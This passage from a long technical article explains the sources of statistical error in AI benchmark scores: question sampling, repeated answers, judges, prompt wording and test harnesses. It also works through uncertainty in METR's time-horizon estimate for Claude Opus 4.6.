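These thresholds apply to the observed difference, so a true difference of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, Miller's formula requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is 15 points for the weakest of the four analyses and roughly 3–6 for the strongest. In one of his examples, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions even with no prediction noise. That example uses a paired variance of 1/9, but his stated assumptions give 1/12, which would reduce the requirement to about 730 questions.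 Both numbers are well above the 164 questions in HumanEval.

Averaging repeated answers also changes what the evaluator measures. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, with one system answering each question correctly 60% of the time and another 61%. Enough repeated answers would make that difference statistically significant. But if each system answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score close to 100%.

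### Which noise is larger

Wang measured the noise for every pair of systems on each benchmark, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. On most benchmarks, paired prediction noise (from repeated answers) exceeded paired data noise (from the choice of questions). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that every system answered about 1,000 times each, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error.

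This is probably because developers train their systems on similar data with similar methods, so the same questions are hard for systems of similar overall ability. Wang also found that the total standard error of a paired difference is roughly the standard error of one score. A simple statistical model explains this. If a system's success rates across questions follow a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is its overall accuracy, most questions are either very easy or very hard for it, and prediction variance is half of the total, *p*(1 − *p*)/2. When two systems have the same success rate on every question, the data noise cancels and their prediction variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), the total variance for one system.

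For a single score, unlike a paired difference, variation between questions (data noise) is often larger than variation between repeated answers. The table on Wang's companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), includes results for 150 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error of a single score is 2.2 points, and data noise alone would produce a standard error of 1.8. For a paired difference, the corresponding figures are 1.9 and 0.22. Data noise therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variance of a single score but only about 1% of that of a paired difference.

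In an independent study, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. Differences between problems accounted for a median of 74% of the variance of a single run's score. On average across the systems, 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs, so there was little variation between runs to average out. For the median system, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%.

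Even with a paired analysis and five runs per problem, the two systems in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were still statistically indistinguishable. Neighbouring systems often have nearly equal scores, and 99 problems is a small sample.

The split also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test on which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the system always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong. Prediction variance falls to zero and data variance triples to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang observed much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at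 0.2, with similar totals. Lowering the temperature therefore turns prediction noise, which averaging repeated answers could remove, into data noise, which remains however many answers are averaged. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which probably contributed to the large share of data variance they found.

In practice, even a temperature of zero leaves some prediction noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three language models, each run in two software frameworks. The score on the same tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

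Wang uses only benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring and treats their questions as independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. SWE-bench also has related questions, and Wang's companion table does not correct for them.

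### What a training curve leaves out

Developers often test a system repeatedly during training and plot its score against the number of training steps. If one curve stays above another throughout, that does not by itself show that its training method is better, because every point comes from the same questions. The jitter in the curves reflects prediction noise and real changes in the system, but contains no information about how the scores would change with different questions.

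In an extreme case, two systems each give the same answer every time they are asked a question, and they get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test would give the same scores. But if the first system would get half of the wider population of questions right, its score on a new random set of 100 would have a standard deviation of 5. The two-question lead is therefore weak evidence that the second system is better across that population.

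The jitter in a training curve is a fair guide to uncertainty when data error is small. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved version of a system and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the paired data error was about one sixth of the prediction error. Data error therefore made up only 1/37 of the variance, or 3%, so the jitter included nearly all of the uncertainty. With one answer per question, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions raised it to 3.5, close to the 3.6 expected from a ratio of one sixth if the true difference stayed constant over those versions.

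Averaging 36 answers would make the prediction error equal to the data error and cut the total to about a quarter. This ratio applies to two closely related systems. Systems from different developers are likely to disagree more about which questions are hard, so a training curve would hide more of the uncertainty.

### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

All these calculations treat the questions as a sample, which some evaluators don't need to do. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential similar questions.

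If the target is benchmark accuracy, the evaluator has every question of interest, and the choice of questions contributes no error. The differences in difficulty between questions are simply a feature of the benchmark. The data term disappears from the formula, leaving *V*<sub>pred</sub>/(*NK*). For the ten-question test with five answers each, the target changes the standard error by more than a factor of two:

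| Target | Error counted | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these ten questions | Prediction only | 5.3 |
| Accuracy on the wider population | Data and prediction | 11.7 |

An evaluator who treats the 50 answers as 50 independent questions gets 7.1 points, which is wrong for both targets. Zhou and colleagues found the same mistake on a larger scale. Pooling all their runs gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves.

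The choice of target can also determine whether one system counts as better than another. Keller and colleagues tested 22 systems on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, states that some pairs of systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. The report also fits a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty. This model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does, but requires further assumptions about the data.

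Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the questions themselves matter. Wang's examples are a set of important unsolved problems and a driving-knowledge test with a published list of questions. A capability forecast almost always needs generalized accuracy, because the forecaster wants to know what a system can do on tasks outside the test. But benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems on LeetCode, and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a sample. Even a correct interval for generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, not real work.

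When a forecaster fits a trend to several systems that took the same test, a set of questions that happens to be too hard or too easy shifts all the scores in the same direction, so most of the error cancels out of the growth rate. Less of it cancels when the systems differ greatly in ability. For example, a test that happens to contain too many questions that the older systems fail and the newer ones solve exaggerates the growth rate.

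## A score that depends on judges, prompts and software

Software can check an answer to HumanEval or SWE-bench by running the code. Many other benchmarks ask for an essay, a conversation or a safe reply to a dangerous request, and another language model, called the judge, scores the result. The score might change with a different judge, or with reworded instructions to the same judge. It also depends on the wording of the questions and on the software that passes them to the system being tested. Most published scores come from one judge, one wording and one piece of software.

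In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) proposes a framework called total evaluation error, which measures the variance from these choices alongside data and prediction noise. It borrows from total survey error, in which survey researchers list every stage at which a poll can go wrong. The mathematics comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational testing. For example, a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variance in marks comes from each, then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the mark would be with more topics or examiners.

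### The model and its assumptions

Messing writes each recorded score as a sum:

*Y* = *μ* + *α*<sub>i</sub> + *ρ*<sub>v</sub> + *τ*<sub>h</sub> + *λ*<sub>m</sub> + two-way interactions + *ε*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α*<sub>i</sub> is the effect of item *i* (a question, or a reply that needs judging), *ρ*<sub>v</sub> is the effect of prompt wording *v*, and *τ*<sub>h</sub> is the effect of the temperature setting. *λ*<sub>m</sub> is the general leniency of judge *m* when Messing studies judging, and the general ability of system *m* when he studies the systems under test. An item-by-judge interaction arises when, for example, a judge of average leniency is unusually strict about jokes. The last term, *ε*, is the remaining variation between repeated runs of the same call.

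Statisticians call this a mixed model because it has both random and fixed factors. Items and wordings are random because the tester could have drawn others and wants an average over all of them. Temperatures and judges are fixed because Messing regards them as deliberate choices rather than samples from a wider population.

The model assumes that repeated calls are interchangeable and that prompt wordings are too, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one wording from another. It also assumes that effects add up, with interactions between pairs of factors but not among three, and that the random effects are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero. Messing simulated five violations of these assumptions and found that the predicted variances were biased by only 9% at most. Real data may violate the assumptions in other ways.

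Once the components are known, the variance of the average score follows. Leaving out the temperature terms, with *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repetitions, it is

*σ*²<sub>α</sub>/*N* + *σ*²<sub>ρ</sub>/*V* + *σ*²<sub>αρ</sub>/(*NV*) + *σ*²<sub>αλ</sub>/(*NM*) + *σ*²<sub>ρλ</sub>/(*VM*) + *σ*²<sub>ε</sub>/(*NVMR*)

Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by *N*. There is no term for the judges' general leniency because the model treats the judges as fixed. A tester who wants the result to hold for other judges has to add one, *σ*²<sub>λ</sub>/*M*, which adding items does not shrink either.

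### Why more questions can make an interval worse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on a benchmark's *N* questions have a standard deviation of 30 points and that judges' leniency has a standard deviation of 3 points. One judge, drawn at random from a large pool, scores every answer. Ignoring interactions between judges and questions, the variance of the average score is 30²/*N* + 3². The usual confidence interval includes only the first term.

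| Questions | Standard error in the usual interval | True standard error | Real coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 83% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 62% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 15% |

Adding questions makes the score slightly more accurate but its interval far more misleading. Using four judges and 400 questions would give a true standard error of 2.1 points. With only one judge, no number of questions could bring the error that low.

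Messing found the same kind of failure in real data. On a set of safety judgements, the usual interval contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for an interval that included the other sources of uncertainty. On the task of rating political ideology on a five-point scale, the figures were 49% and 93%.

Leaving these sources out also gives developers a way to inflate their scores. If a developer tries ten configurations that differ only by chance and reports the best, the reported score is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. With 27 configurations, the average excess is about 2.0. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two systems' answers, and published only the top scorer. The variants presumably differed in quality as well as luck, so not all of the winner's lead was noise. But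 reporting only the best score turns random error into an upward bias, which no interval around that score will show.

### Safety verdicts and exam questions

The largest source of variance depends on the task. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing collected replies from four AI systems to 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm, which left 141 items after he dropped three refusals. Three judges labelled each item safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, repeating each combination eight times. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

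The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges largely agreed on what proportion of replies were safe, but not on which ones. They were unanimous on most items, and their disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing tested three AI systems on 200 of its questions. Differences in difficulty between questions in the same category accounted for 43% of the variance. Another 21% came from the interaction between question and system, because a question that is hard for one system can be easy for another, and 20% came from randomness in the answers. The general effect of prompt wording accounted for about 0.5%.

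Much of the contrast comes from MMLU having an answer key. Judges of safety have to decide what counts as "safe", and they use different standards. MMLU's correct answers are already fixed, so most of the remaining variation comes from how hard the questions are and for which models. Messing suggests that objective and subjective tests may differ in this way generally, but his evidence comes from only a few tasks.

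The exact shares don't carry over to other tests. When Messing analysed the safety verdicts on a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. The share also depends on which judges are on the panel. In a separate check, it was 61% of the variance with three frontier judges from different companies, but 28% with three judges whose weights are openly available.

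### Choosing a better design

In generalizability theory, a prediction for a new design is called a decision study, or D-study. Messing compared 360 designs for the safety test, starting from 141 items with one wording, one judge and one run. Using three wordings and three judges cuts the standard error by 49% but takes nine times as many judgments. The full experiment, with five wordings, three judges and eight runs, takes 120 times as many judgments as the starting design and reduces the error by a further 3%.

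Doubling the number of items reduces variance by 38.7%, more than any other single change. The reduction would be 50% if every component of the variance shrank in proportion as items were added. On MMLU, once the test had used all 200 available questions, extra runs of the same prompt barely reduced the error, whereas spending the same money on new wordings roughly halved it.

A tester can find the largest source of error cheaply. Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions. The smallest such pilot takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar, but it can't measure precisely how much each source contributes. Even with three wordings or judges, nominal 95% intervals cover the true value only 80–90% of the time unless the tester corrects them with a bootstrap.

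### Typos and paraphrases

The prompt's 0.5% share of the variance on MMLU looks hard to reconcile with Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues. Brittlebench attributed about half of the variance in most of the open-weight systems it covered to changes in the prompt, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU the share was over half.

The two figures measure different things. Messing's 0.5% covers only how much a wording raises or lowers scores on all questions together. Brittlebench's within-question share also includes answers that flip between right and wrong on individual questions, whether because of the wording or by chance.

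The studies also alter prompts in different ways. Messing asked a language model to rephrase an instruction without changing its meaning, and he describes the resulting estimate as a lower bound. Brittlebench includes paraphrases but also much more disruptive changes, such as deleted words, stray spaces, rows of quotation marks, and typos added to each word with a probability of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on six multiple-choice tests with the original prompts. Paraphrasing lowered its average by at most 0.4 points, typos by 4.3 and stray spaces by 6.5. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost up to 5.7 points when prompts were paraphrased.

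So the results are compatible, but it would be a mistake to conclude that clean paraphrases hardly matter. Both shares describe the variance of single answers, and a forecaster uses the average over a whole benchmark. Suppose a system gets 80% on MMLU, so the variance of one answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16:

- **A general prompt effect of 0.5%** has a variance of 0.0008. It moves every question together, so with one wording its standard deviation in the final score is 2.8 points, however many questions there are.
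- **A within-question share of 50%** has a variance of 0.08. If the flips are independent across MMLU's 14,079 questions, they almost cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.24 points.

The share that is a hundred times smaller therefore produces an error more than ten times larger. The 2.8 points is a rough figure, because Messing estimated the component from a few wordings and the effect was small for two of his three systems. The losses from typos show that the flips in Brittlebench were not all independent either. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight systems in 63% of cases.

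### Are the judges a sample?

Messing treats judges as fixed, but other researchers treat them as random. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) compared seven AI raters and two human raters of essays in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. They treated these raters as representative of a larger set of possible raters because they wanted their conclusions to apply to raters outside the study.

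Whether a judge's leniency counts as error depends on the claim, as with a fixed benchmark and a wider population of questions. In the invented example, leniency adds no error to a claim about that one judge's score, but 3 points to a claim about suitable judges in general. If only six suitable judges exist and the tester averages the scores of three chosen at random, the variance from leniency is 3²/3 × (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 1.8, an error of 1.3 points. Using all six would reduce this error to zero.

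Treating AI judges as a random sample is an idealisation, because nobody draws them at random from a defined population and a few companies make most of them. It still seems the better choice for a capability forecast, since a forecaster rarely cares about one particular judge's scores, and that judge may no longer be available when the next system needs scoring.

Comparing two systems removes some of the problem. If one judge scores both, its general leniency cancels. A judge's partiality towards one of the systems does not cancel, and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of it there is. He collected 350,000 judgements from nine judges on four sets of questions and calculated a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the coefficient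 approaches

*σ*²<sub>s</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>s</sub> + *σ*²<sub>sj</sub>)

where *σ*²<sub>s</sub> is the variance between systems and *σ*²<sub>sj</sub> is the system-by-judge interaction. More questions cannot lift the score above this ceiling.

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the analyst includes. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges, well below the customary standard of 0.8, but the nine included an old judge and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.798, and on the other three question sets it was above 0.8.

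It also depends on the judge's task. Those figures come from judges who marked each answer from 0 to 5. When they picked the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A tester can cancel that bias by running each comparison in both orders, whereas correcting for partiality in marks requires more judges.

### Agreement and correctness

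Judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong, as related climate models can. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Software can also create false consistency. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of repeated calls returned an identical stored reply, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Checking whether the labels are correct requires an outside standard. Messing used 50 replies about state institutions that nine people had rated for favourability towards one country or another. A single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76% of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. The human majority is an imperfect standard, however, because individual raters agreed only moderately.

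Disagreement was nevertheless a useful warning. The AI verdicts departed from the human majority most often on the items where they varied most (the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.68). Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a shared blind spot produces no variance. The method also cannot detect missing questions, such as coded hate speech left out of a toxicity benchmark.

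### One system, two scores

The harness, the software that connects an AI system to a test, can matter more than any of these factors. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a player solves them compared with people. On the same day in September 2026, the foundation that runs it published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from the same system and the same set of games but different harnesses.

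According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every developer's system the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the system's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every setting:

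| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness accounts for 85% of the variance in these twelve scores, reasoning effort for 8%, and their interaction for 7% (which includes any chance variation between runs). Resampling the games could not have shown the harness's effect, because a bootstrap of one harness's results contains no information about the other. It gives a range around 62.7% for the Standard results and around 99.9% for the Adapter results.

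Whether the gap counts as measurement error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. According to ARC Prize, one harness measures how systems compare under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a system performs with its developer's own tools. There is no population of harnesses to average over, so it makes sense to treat the harness as fixed and report both results, as ARC Prize now plans to do. The second result is probably more relevant to a forecast of what people will be able to do with a commercial product.

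A trend that mixes the two can overstate progress. OpenAI's previous system, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%. The comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness was 55 points.

When the harness changes partway through a series of scores, the only reliable correction is to run the older systems again on the new harness. Subtracting a constant doesn't work because the size of the effect varies from system to system. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points. Astra gained between 36 and 80 points from similar changes,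 depending on its reasoning effort, although on a different set of games.

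## The time horizon of one AI system, Claude Opus 4.6

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR obtains this estimate by fitting a curve to task results, so parameter and structural error can affect it as well as measurement error, even though it involves no growth rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) recalculates the figure under many assumptions. It uses Opus 4.6 for most of its examples because, of the systems METR had tested by March 2026, Opus 4.6 came closest to the upper limit of the tasks, where assumptions matter most.

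### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The current suite has 228, in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take people anywhere from one second to about 30 hours. METR works in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there are no usable timings, so METR relies on an expert's estimate.
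2. The AI system attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. A hierarchical bootstrap over families, then tasks, then attempts gives a 95% interval.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

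Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the task length at which that chance is one half, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

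Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

*t*<sub>p</sub> = *h* (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% it is *h*(1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, which is much shorter than *h* if the curve is shallow. In Barry's results, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. With those constants, the curve gives a success rate of 91% on 15-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR's data end well before the curve gets near zero.

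### The choice of tasks

METR's interval often extends a factor of two in each direction, and Barry attributes this mainly to the choice of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which announced the current suite, gives some evidence for this. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the new tasks with two different pieces of testing software and got estimates of 116 and 119 minutes. When METR changed the tasks as well as the software, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

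Long tasks matter most for estimating the time horizon of a system like Opus 4.6. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, the system succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of under four minutes, so those tasks provide almost no information about where its success rate falls to one half. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more. The old suite had 14 tasks of that length, and adding the others lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A METR researcher replied to the critique that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately.

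The choice of tasks matters partly because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for an AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and another third never. If it had an even chance of solving each task, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time.

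Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 26 systems to test whether attempts are independent. If they were, and the fitted curves gave the right chances of success, all attempts would have the same result in about 60% of the sets of attempts at one task. In the data, all attempts had the same result in 83% of the sets.

Repeated attempts at the same task therefore add little information. Suppose GPT-5 solves the remaining third of those tasks half the time. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is then two thirds. By the formula given earlier for related climate models, six attempts at one task provide only as much information as 1.4 attempts at separate tasks. Counting every attempt as a separate task would again make the interval about half the correct width, but METR's bootstrap largely avoids this by resampling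 whole tasks and families.

Barry also recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public. Most estimates moved by 5–10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. For example, Opus 4.6 always solved one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Contamination could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of problem in general. He suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, METR's interval already covers it as part of the task-sampling error.

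All the systems take the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. But in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa (2026) sees little point in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### The shape of the curve

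A logistic curve approaches 100% success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail even trivial ones. These failures have a large effect on the fit, because a failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 adds ten times as much to the loss being minimized as one with a predicted probability of 1 in 2 (ln 1,000 = 6.9, against ln 2 = 0.7). The fitted curve is therefore shallower. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so a shallower curve can match the system's many successes on them only if it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

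Barry demonstrated the problem by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The critique of METR's benchmark gives another sign that the curve is too shallow. Opus 4.6 solved 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, but the fitted constants imply success rates of only 81–91%.

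Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's code also made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The fit included a penalty on *β*², a technique called regularization. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes already includes this correction, so the mistake no longer contributes to its error. The earlier intervals could not have revealed the mistake, because every bootstrap sample went through the same code.

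Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One caps the probability of success at 99.5%, so that failures on easy tasks affect the fit less. Another gives all systems the same *β*, and a third uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% estimate, by up to 35%.

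He then compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and measuring its error on the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared slope *β* predicted best, apparently because a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below METR's published figure.

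Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They fitted one flexible curve for all 26 systems that converts human time into difficulty for an AI system. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A system therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

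They tested their two models by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting the models to four and predicting the fifth. On all 12 measures of accuracy, both models did better than the shared-slope logistic curve, which beat METR's standard curve on 11. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest systems the three curves nearly coincide. The flat region therefore hardly changes the estimate for Opus 4.6, though it could distort a trend that passes through it.

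Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also raises a question of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the ability it is taken to measure. Their models estimate each system's general ability on the suite without reference to hours. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's figure may work best as an ability score expressed in hours. There is also no guarantee that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

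### Noise in the task lengths

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. Barry compared different people's timings of the same task and estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the true length. For experts' estimates, the factor is four. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have no human timings.

This noise tends to raise the measured horizon of a strong system. A task recorded as 20 hours long is more likely to be an overestimated 12-hour task than an underestimated 33-hour one, because very long tasks are rare in the suite. Some successes on medium tasks therefore count as successes on long ones. As a simple check, Barry reduced every length above eight hours to eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15%.

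He also used simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it:

1. Multiply the recorded task lengths by random errors whose variance (on a log scale) is *λ* times that of the noise already in the data.
2. Refit the success curve, and repeat with 200 sets of random errors for each value of *λ*.
3. Fit a trend of the form exp(*bλ*) to the ratio between the new horizons and the original one.
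4. Extend the trend back to *λ* = −1, which represents lengths without any noise.

For Opus 4.6, *b* is about 0.45. Doubling the noise variance (*λ* = 1) multiplies the horizon by about 1.57, so removing the noise should divide it by the same amount. This gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% less than METR's figure. The correction is very uncertain. In individual simulations with doubled noise, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0 to 150%, and the last step extends the trend into a range where there can be no data. Barry suggests a reduction of 25–40% for Opus 4.6, but cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

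SIMEX also assumes that recorded task lengths scatter around the true ones, as timings do. With experts' estimates, the true lengths may instead scatter around the recorded ones, as they would if a researcher wrote "eight hours" for every task that looked like a day's work. This is called Berkson error, and it flattens a success curve without shifting its midpoint much. Adding artificial noise would still raise the horizon, so SIMEX would correct for a bias that was never there. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes this point about a different statistic from METR's data, and notes that a rising SIMEX trend does not show which kind of error is present. Most of the long tasks have only estimates, so the doubt is greatest near the horizon of Opus 4.6.

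### How the errors combine

Barry applied the noise correction to several curves, both with all the tasks and with only the private ones. (The approximate figures in the first column follow from his percentages.)

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's) | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
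| Logistic, shared *β* | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Highest divided by lowest | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

The curves nearly match once the noise is removed, because the correction lowers METR's estimate by 36% but the shared-slope estimate by only 6%. Applied alone, the shared slope lowers METR's estimate by 30%, and removing the public tasks lowers it by 40%. If these three effects were independent, combining them would give 3 hours 11 minutes, but the actual result is 5 hours 36 minutes. In doublings, the separate changes add up to −1.9, while the combined change is −1.1.

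The effects overlap because noise in the task lengths flattens the success curve, and a shared slope prevents much of that flattening from affecting Opus 4.6. An error budget that listed "curve" and "task lengths" as independent would count part of the same error twice.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | In doublings | Part of METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 each way | ±1.0 | Yes |
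| Public tasks removed | 40% lower | −0.7 | Yes, if due to chance |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | 0 to −0.6 | No |
| Noise in task lengths | About 25–40% lower | −0.4 to −0.7 | No |
| Penalty mistake (corrected) | Had raised recent systems' horizons | Up to −0.3 | No |

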